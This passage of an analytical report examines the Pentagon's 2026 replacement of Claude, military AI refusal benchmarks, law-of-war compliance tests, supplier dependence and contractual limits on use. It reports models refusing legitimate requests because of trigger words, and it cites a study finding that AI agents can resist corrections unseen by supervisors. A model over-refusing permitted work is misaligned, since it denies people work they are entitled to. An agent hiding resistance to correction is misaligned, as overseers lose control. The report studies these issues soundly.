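That is only a possibility, because EdgeRunner tested the public versions. Anthropic had separate models for government, and the military now has its own version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, for work with controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise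 genAI portal*). No public test shows how often ChatGPT Mil refuses, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to make it refuse less than GPT-5.2 did.

Two independent tests had more mixed results for Claude. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to make decisions in 136 battles based on real wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4 percent. The models rank in the same order as in EdgeRunner's study, but the gaps are much smaller.

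In MA-Bench, however, a Claude model was the only one with any refusals. A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in the middle of 9 of its 50 briefs, all nine in two of the ten scenarios. Claude Opus 5 finished all 30 of its briefs, and the other companies' models finished all of theirs. Claude is therefore not always the more willing choice, but the evidence suggests that the Pentagon did not get rid of an unusually reluctant model.

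### Why another study found almost no refusals

Two months after EdgeRunner's study, a team at Virginia Tech reported results that seem to contradict it. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 military questions to 21 models. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of them, and most refused none.

The choice of models doesn't explain most of the difference between the two tests' results. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions and none of Virginia Tech's. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions and 1.3 percent of Virginia Tech's.

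The difference comes from the questions. ARMOR 2025 uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models know the rules on the law of war, the use of force and government ethics. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks which principle decides whether it may go ahead. Another asks how quickly an ethics official must answer an inquiry about a senior officer's financial disclosure. A model can pick the right option without telling anyone how to hurt people, and the right option is often the cautious one.

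Johns and colleagues also edited violence out of the questions by hand, so that any remaining refusals would reflect a poor grasp of military rules, not a filter reacting to a word. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed much of what EdgeRunner was trying to measure. In addition, Claude, GPT and Gemini models had drafted the questions, and a model is unlikely to write a question it would refuse to answer.

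The wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defend computer networks, so every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 30.5 percent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of similar requests without them. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused even some of ARMOR's milder questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words like "engage".

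The two refusal studies are compatible because EdgeRunner tested models on questions containing material likely to trigger refusals, while Virginia Tech used questions without such material. A bomb-disposal technician's experience would probably be closer to EdgeRunner's results, and a legal adviser's to Virginia Tech's. An office choosing a model would learn more from testing a few hundred of its own questions than from either study.

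### Knowing the law and applying it

A low refusal rate is useful only if the answers are good, which for military models includes respecting the law of war. Results on this measure also depend on the kind of test. In ARMOR 2025, the best models averaged 95.4 percent, and Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 88.7 percent.

WARBENCH tested models on battlefield decisions instead of multiple-choice questions. Identifying a relevant law without prompting is much harder than recognizing it in a multiple-choice question. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 percent of the situations where the law applied, compared with 31.0 to 38.5 percent for three small models with about 3 or 4 billion parameters. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protected these targets.

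Compressing the small models to fit on weaker hardware lowered their scores further. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31.0 percent to 7.5 percent when the researchers stored each of its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. The grading may have favored the large models somewhat, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were two of the three judges, but that can't explain a gap of more than 50 points.

EdgeRunner's model is at least five times the size of those three and was trained on military doctrine, so it would probably do better. Much of the model is compressed to 4 bits, but OpenAI released the original in that form and presumably designed it to work with that compression. None of the four tests in the company's 2025 paper was specifically about the law of war.

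Li and colleagues also found that a model's refusals were a poor indicator of its legal judgment. Commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad. Such filters protect civilians unevenly, so removing them may reduce protection less than it seems. But once a model answers nearly everything, the main safeguards left are its understanding of the law and the person reading its answer.

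## What happened when the military moved off Claude

Many people who used Claude at the Pentagon didn't want to lose it when the ban began. Staff, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, in a story published on 19 March 2026 (reprinted in Air Force Times, 2026). One contractor called it "the best" and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also said career IT staff hated the move off Claude because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI.

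An official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, which several people said was widely used at the Pentagon. They also stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Another senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they shouldn't rely on a single tool.

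People mostly obeyed the order, though not always quickly. "No one wants to end their career over this," one official said. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were stalling because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement. Contractors were deciding whether to switch to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Nobody in the story mentioned switching to a startup.

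These interviews are good evidence that the change was disruptive, but weaker evidence that Claude was the better model, since people tend to prefer a tool they already know. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a more convincing remark from before the ban. An official who was criticizing Anthropic as the most "ideological" of the AI companies still conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because its rivals were "just behind" on specialized government work.

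### Why swapping models takes work

Claude was one part of larger systems. Scientific American explained that engineers had to remove each connection to it separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network.

Replacing Claude in Maven, Palantir's targeting software, was the biggest job. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

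Suppose a workflow prompts Claude to list every vehicle sighting in fifty intelligence reports, with times and coordinates, and then plots the list on a map. Given the same prompt, another model might format the coordinates differently or leave out sightings it rates as doubtful. The map would then be wrong or empty, even if the new model interpreted the reports just as well. Someone would have to rewrite the prompt and check the results, then repeat the process for every other workflow.

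Users also have to adapt, because each model makes its own typical mistakes and they have learned to watch for Claude's. A defense official told Defense One (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours "training" the model that parts of Central Command used in the war with Iran. The official said that a command that had put more combat data through Claude than through ChatGPT would get better results from Claude. This training may have changed the model itself, but more likely it refined the prompts and data that went into it. Either way, Claude's advantage would shrink as the command put the same hours into a new model.

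Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, which would have meant waiting until 2027. Maven switched models much faster. Palantir probably saved time by keeping the platform and changing only the models inside it. The Pentagon had also cleared eight companies in May to put their AI on classified networks.

### Whether the Pentagon met its deadline

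On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 12 March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said that his company's products still ran with Anthropic's models and would "probably" work with others in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

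Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

In late May the military still relied heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If both reports are right, Maven finished switching between late May and about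 July, three to five months after the ban.

The formal deadline was 29 September. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). His statement is consistent with the Pentagon having met the deadline but doesn't prove that it did. According to Michael, the last tenth of the work lay outside Palantir's software, where Sankar had less reason to know what was happening. Sankar also had a commercial interest in saying that customers had noticed nothing. His claim of no operational impact is hard to reconcile with the staff who went back to Excel, unless he meant only combat operations.

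The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced that the last tenth moved on time. Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or something else, so the remainder could have been a few minor programs or the hardest ones. Some critical work may also have been exempt. Maven almost certainly met the deadline, and the rest probably did or came close.

Unlike the rest of the department, the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. By 23 June, parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Other parts apparently still had it, nearly four months after the ban.

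### The models that took Claude's place

Michael's remarks about what Maven's users thought of ChatGPT and Grok suggest that both were among the replacements there. For the department as a whole, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said that people building AI applications choose which model to use. Neither man said how much of the work each model was doing.

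GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work, is a separate case because Claude was apparently never on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 24 February that Anthropic was the only one of its peers still not supplying a new internal military network, almost certainly GenAI.mil. The portal had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In April the Pentagon added two newer versions of Gemini, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026). It added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August.

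In August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on a portal that more than 1.7 million people, out of a workforce of over 3 million, had used since its launch, according to MeriTalk. Fortune (2026) called Claude "notably absent" from the August additions, but ChatGPT and Grok did not replace it on the portal.

Neither Michael nor Sankar mentioned Smack or EdgeRunner, and no public account of the change describes either company's software as replacing Claude. Sankar's list does include Nemotron, which is mildly encouraging for EdgeRunner because it shows that the department will use open-weight models, the kind EdgeRunner builds its products from. But it also means that an office can get such a model without EdgeRunner, so the company would have to convince that office that its military training and offline software were worth paying for.

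Smack is also trying to sell faster planning to a military that already has Maven, whose maker promises much the same thing. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. Both that figure and Smack's 15 minutes come from the vendors themselves, and they may not cover the same steps.

Some officers may have called startups in the spring because they were losing Claude, but that reason had mostly gone by late summer, when Maven was running on other models. Smack signed its agreement with Special Operations Command in October, so a shortage of frontier models is unlikely to explain that deal, unless the command had begun preparing it in the spring.

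### What users thought of the new models

The Pentagon began testing alternatives with its own staff at the start of March, within days of Hegseth's announcement. A senior defense official told Bloomberg that 25 "power users", who already used the department's AI tools heavily, were trying models from OpenAI, Google and others. These users came from five regional commands and worked on a platform separate from Maven.

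The official said the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from people having already tailored their work to Claude. Some testers had expected to prefer Claude, but the Pentagon met less resistance than it had feared.

That is modestly good news for the replacements, since heavy users were the most likely to notice a worse model. But the official gave no scores or rankings and didn't say whether Claude was in the test. The testers also worked for a department that had just banned Claude, so some may have withheld complaints. The official said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

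By September Michael was more enthusiastic. He said Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He didn't say how many users he had heard from or how they had compared the models. He had also written the memo that justified the ban, so he had a reason to pass on favorable comments.

Even so, he may well be right about ChatGPT. The department was unlikely to install new versions of Claude after banning it, so users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model from early 2026 or before. Many could have preferred ChatGPT because it was newer, even if OpenAI wasn't the better supplier. Grok's speed is useful, but it doesn't resolve the contractor's complaint in March that Grok gave inconsistent answers.

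Vincent also spoke to officials who used GenAI.mil, and one of them was much less happy. This official pays for Claude at home and said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with it there as in four hours on government systems.

But most of that gap may have little to do with the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model automatically, and that it couldn't be used to build agents or work inside an email inbox.

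Suppose an official has to answer 60 emails about late spare parts, using figures from a spreadsheet. An agent with access to the inbox and the spreadsheet could draft all the replies in one go for the official to check. With only a chat window, the official has to copy in each email and the right figures, then copy out the reply. At three minutes an email, that takes three hours however good the model is.

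The official compared Claude at home, where it had its full set of tools, to other companies' models in a restricted portal at work. A fair test would give Claude and ChatGPT the same tools and task. ChatGPT at home might have saved just as much time. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon would probably have added Claude to GenAI.mil under the same restrictions.

The restrictions may not have applied to everyone. A July photograph with Vincent's article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Perhaps the official didn't have access to that feature yet, or wanted agents that could do more. ChatGPT and Grok had been on the portal for less than two weeks, so the complaint may mostly reflect months of using Gemini.

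Another official used GenAI.mil for "anything I can" and had told staff to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. That shows enthusiasm for AI in general but is little evidence of which model is best.

Michael's verdict and the complaint about GenAI.mil concern different systems, so both could be true. Maven's users may have been content with ChatGPT while office staff on the unclassified portal lacked basic features. The developers who lost Claude Code have a stronger complaint about the ban, since the Pentagon took away a working tool. Nobody has reported publicly whether its replacement, if they got one, works as well.

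### Doubts in October

On 26 October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was "still unclear" whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

The two articles they linked as evidence of that struggle were more than seven months old. One was the Reuters story of 19 March, and the other was Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, published on 7 March, eight days after Hegseth announced the ban. Both appeared before Maven changed models, so they can't show that the military was still struggling in October. Michael's and Sankar's much more recent statements suggest that it wasn't, although both men had an interest in saying the change had gone well.

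It is more reasonable to doubt whether the replacement is adequate. Moving the work to another model shows that the new model runs, but not that its summaries are as accurate or that it finds as many of the important reports. The only public evidence on that is Michael's secondhand account and a test without published results. Maven's spread doesn't settle the question either. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened the system to all its commands in October, but the Corps had arranged the license more than a year earlier, when Claude was still in use.

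The answer also depends on which version of Claude the replacement has to match. In May, Michael expected that every month or two Anthropic's rivals would release models with "similar capabilities" to its best. By October, they had had eight months to catch up with the version the military was using in February, and some of their models had probably passed it. The version the official was paying for at home was harder to match, because Anthropic had kept improving Claude too.

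## Whether more suppliers means less dependence and fewer limits on use

By October 2026 the Pentagon no longer depended on a single AI company for its classified work, and it had managed this without Smack or EdgeRunner. The startups could still reduce the military's dependence, but only in some respects. Jason Rathje, who leads the public-sector division of the AI company webAI, told Defense One that defense organizations want "sovereignty", meaning control over the model, the data and the infrastructure. Few products offer control over all three.

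### Service, permission and the underlying model

The most obvious dependence is on a supplier's continuing service. A cloud model works only while somebody keeps it running in a data center and the connection holds. In the field, that connection may be another company's product, such as SpaceX's Starlink. Saltsman warned in Fox News' *Army developing AI 'brain' for next generation of military robots* that using Starlink also reveals the user's position to the enemy.

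A model that runs on a laptop avoids these problems. If EdgeRunner went bankrupt, a medic's copy of its assistant would keep working. It would stop getting updates, which would matter little for treating a broken leg but a lot for identifying a new enemy drone.

The Pentagon may have become more dependent on a supplier's service when it dropped Claude. Anthropic had told the California court that it couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software it uses to enforce limits. OpenAI can update the stack's classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. By these accounts, OpenAI is better able than Anthropic was to change its AI's behavior during an operation, as Michael had feared a supplier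 might.

The military can also depend on a supplier's permission, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. Open weights reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the model's developer may attach conditions to the license and EdgeRunner may add its own. However, neither can see or stop a forbidden use on a disconnected laptop. The type of contract also matters, because the government buys AI in several ways that divide rights and leverage differently, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

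Dependence on whoever made the underlying model is harder to escape. EdgeRunner builds on models from OpenAI and Mistral, so its products can inherit those models' faults, as happened with the OpenAI model's refusals. Further training might not remove a deliberately hidden flaw. An office that bought both ChatGPT and EdgeRunner 20B to avoid relying on one company would still have OpenAI's work in both products. Smack trains its main models itself, so it depends less on other model developers.

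### How a shared model changes the odds

Suppose a headquarters has two AI suppliers, and each is unavailable 10 percent of the time, or about 36 days a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent), or about four days a year.

Now suppose both suppliers build on the same open-weight model, and it is out of use 5 percent of the time, perhaps because security staff suspend every product that contains it while they investigate a flaw. Those outages stop both suppliers at once. If each supplier is still down 10 percent of the time overall, its own separate faults must stop it on one in 19 of the remaining days. Both suppliers have separate faults on the same day on only one in 361 of those days. In total, both are down about 5.3 percent of the time, or 19 days a year.

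The table shows what happens if the headquarters then adds a third supplier.

| Suppliers | Time with none available | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated suppliers | 1.0% | 4 |
| Two that share a model | 5.3% | 19 |
| Three that share a model | 5.0% | 18 |
| Two that share a model, plus an unrelated one that is down 20% of the time | 1.1% | 4 |

Adding a third supplier saves about one day a year if it uses the same underlying model, and about 15 if it is unrelated, even though the unrelated supplier fails twice as often as the others.

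These numbers are invented, but they show why counting suppliers is a poor measure of independence. Suppliers can also share weaknesses besides a common model. ChatGPT and Gemini both need a connection, so jamming could cut off both at once, while EdgeRunner's assistant would keep working. For a unit near the front, jamming is probably a bigger risk than a flaw in OpenAI's open-weight model, so EdgeRunner would be a better backup for ChatGPT than Gemini would, despite using OpenAI's work. For an office in Washington with a reliable connection, Gemini would probably be better.

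A government ban on one company could also remove another company's product. If the department designated OpenAI as it did Anthropic, it would have to decide whether the ban covered EdgeRunner's versions of OpenAI's models.

### Small companies and Palantir

Small companies also bring risks. Smack was growing rapidly but still expected to have only roughly 85 employees by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web. If it closed, installed copies of Omega might keep running, but someone else would have to retrain the models as weapons and enemy tactics changed. Smack is hard to copy, and therefore hard to replace, because of the simulated environment in which it trains its models. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that this environment "is really our advantage".

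EdgeRunner depends more on outside developers than Smack does, but another contractor could rebuild something similar from the same public models. The military could reduce the risk with Smack by securing a right to its code and training environment if the company failed. It isn't publicly known whether any of Smack's contracts include such a right.

A bigger company could also buy either startup, then change its terms or drop the product. If the buyer already supplied the Pentagon, the military would have one fewer supplier.

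Palantir is a more immediate concern, because several suppliers' models reach the military through its software. Google was the main industry partner in Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System, but it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They argue that renting technology this way limits the military's ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions.

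Palantir's platform makes it easier for the military to drop a model developer, as Maven's quick move off Claude showed, but harder to drop Palantir. Putting a startup's model inside Maven wouldn't change that.

An agency that owns its model may still depend on another company's software. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes an arrangement in which agencies train Nemotron, NVIDIA's open-weight model, on their own data and own the result, but Palantir's software controls which data users may access. EdgeRunner also has an intermediary, having agreed in 2025 to deploy its software through Second Front's platform (Second Front, 2025).

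Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain AI infrastructure, especially data systems, while still buying some commercial technology. They admit this would cost more at first. But unlike hiring more model suppliers, it would address the dependence on Palantir.

### The safeguard that edge models remove

A supplier cannot supervise a model that runs without its involvement. OpenAI gave this as one reason for keeping its Pentagon models off edge devices, where it saw a "possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons". OpenAI said its agreement protects three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

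Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle to some weapons, such as drones that have to choose targets after losing contact and so need a model on board. The safeguard is much weaker while the connection works, because a cloud model could still recommend targets to an operator who approves each one without checking it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers couldn't tell whether anyone had reviewed a target before the strike.

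Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, calls the distinction between targeting advice and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people tend to trust the machine's recommendations. Khlaaf argues that a model too unreliable to run a weapon is also too unreliable to advise on targets. This argument is too strong for cases where officers have time to check the advice.

OpenAI's contract leaves another gap because it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that Hegseth's January AI memo apparently removed one such requirement for operators of autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if those later change. But the two signed after the January memo, so the change might already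 count as existing policy.

EdgeRunner is developing a model for robots that may have to act alone, a use that OpenAI said its agreement would prevent for its own models. The robots in the project, a collaboration with the Army Research Laboratory, are meant to scout routes, carry ammunition, detect explosives and report enemy activity. None of those jobs involves firing a weapon. A person can control the robot remotely, but if jamming breaks the link, the onboard model "can still continue the mission", Saltsman told Fox News.

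OpenAI's safeguard also covers only the models it supplies under that agreement. Through EdgeRunner 20B, soldiers can still use OpenAI's technology offline, where OpenAI can't monitor them.

### What Smack and EdgeRunner say about limits

Both startups say they keep people in control. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that once a commander has chosen one of Omega's options, the next step is to execute it. The description of co-founder Clint Alanis's interview on Robots and Red Tape promises faster decisions "while maintaining human oversight". Markoff's call in August for more autonomy fits this if a commander chooses the plan and software does more of the work before and after. None of these statements establishes whether Smack would let its software send a target directly to a weapon.

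EdgeRunner is more specific about its agent, WarClaw, which searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. According to Defense One, the operator must approve the agent's strategy for completing a task, and people can audit what it did. This rule is useful for office work, but a robot whose communications are jammed can't get an operator's approval. Someone would have to decide beforehand what it may do alone, and Saltsman didn't tell Fox News what those limits would be.

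Permission to use an AI model also doesn't guarantee control over it. According to a Cornell paper cited by Defense One, AI agents can misinterpret instructions or resist corrections in ways their supervisors can't see. An officer might approve a plan to "search the eastern route" without knowing that the agent had misidentified the route. An audit could reveal the mistake, but perhaps only after the mission.

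Saltsman's concern about surveillance is what AI companies learn about their users. "They want to learn more about you," he said in Blaze Media's *'They want to spy on you'*, explaining why popular AI programs don't run offline. An offline model keeps a soldier's questions from the company that made it, but it doesn't stop an analyst from loading purchased records of Americans' locations into it.

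Neither startup seems to have said publicly that it would refuse to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and neither has published limits comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. That doesn't mean either is building such tools, and domestic surveillance has little to do with Smack's strike planning.

### Did the ban teach suppliers to drop their limits?

The ban showed suppliers that refusing the Pentagon could be expensive, and competition adds to the pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want," according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Jessica Tillipman, 2026). Using several suppliers at once also makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own policy, since the military can take the work elsewhere, according to an analysis from Fudan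 University in Shanghai.

However, the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on use before it banned Anthropic. Hegseth's January memo required the "any lawful use" clause and told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Suppliers would have faced that demand even if the Pentagon had let Anthropic's contract expire instead of banning the company.

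The large companies also kept some limits. OpenAI said it opposed Anthropic's designation and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms OpenAI received. Three days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI added language against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired data, which Amodei had warned about. According to the Fudan analysis, Google reportedly accepted use for "any lawful government purpose" in April, in a classified agreement that also included language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

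The suppliers seem to have given up the power to decide what their limits mean. Tillipman explains that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions it could enforce, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. So the main lesson of the ban may have been to word limits so that the Pentagon makes the final decision.

Public pressure helped push OpenAI to add language on surveillance. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and users were boycotting ChatGPT. Smack and EdgeRunner face much less of this pressure because they have few employees and no comparable consumer business. Markoff says Smack looks for people who are comfortable building software to work out "how do we crush our adversary". If such companies take on more of the military's AI work, fewer employees and customers will be in a position to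 object.

### Who should set the rules

The department argues that the law and officials answerable to voters should decide how the military fights. Michael said that nobody can put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". Thayer, who backed the department in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thinks a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

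This is a strong argument against letting a company decide which missions go ahead. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company that wants to prevent a disaster may know far less about the operation than the people running it.

According to Platformer, Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to telling the military it couldn't use a particular aircraft for a particular mission. The comparison works better for surveillance than for weapons. Aircraft manufacturers don't choose missions, but they do tell pilots how much weight a plane can carry. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was also about its product's limits, because it thought its models weren't reliable enough. That objection isn't an attempt to choose the military's enemies, and the Pentagon could reasonably test the reliability claim for itself.

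Thayer's principle also doesn't show that the defense secretary should decide alone. Congress answers to voters too, and it can write rules that bind every supplier and future administrations. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that Anthropic's refusal can't constrain the government for long because officials can buy unrestricted AI elsewhere. Project Maven supports this, since it continued after Google withdrew.

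Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because they bind only the parties that sign them and companies can negotiate them without public debate. Their wording can also be open to broad interpretation. OpenAI's added language, for example, bars the military from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance. If an analyst used purchased phone records to trace a foreign suspect's contacts and the results included 200 Americans, the department could say it never intended to monitor them.

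A supplier that disagreed would have few good options. Under an ordinary federal contract, it would usually have to keep working and seek compensation after the surveillance had happened. The usual disputes law doesn't cover Other Transaction agreements, so under one of those the supplier would have only the protections it had negotiated. It could terminate the contract if the terms allowed, but that wouldn't undo the surveillance.

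Tillipman thinks technical controls such as OpenAI's may be the most meaningful protection, because they could block a forbidden use before it happens. But it is unclear what would happen if they blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. OpenAI also couldn't operate those controls on a disconnected laptop.

Procurement could still be useful if the government set the same requirements for every supplier. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use procurement to turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements before a system enters service. For example, the military could require every targeting product, including those that run offline, to record who approved each strike and how long they spent reviewing it. Inspectors could check the records when a device reconnected. Unlike OpenAI's cloud-only rule,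 this requirement would also cover models that run on local devices, and it wouldn't give any supplier a veto. But the department could drop it at any time unless Congress had written it into law.
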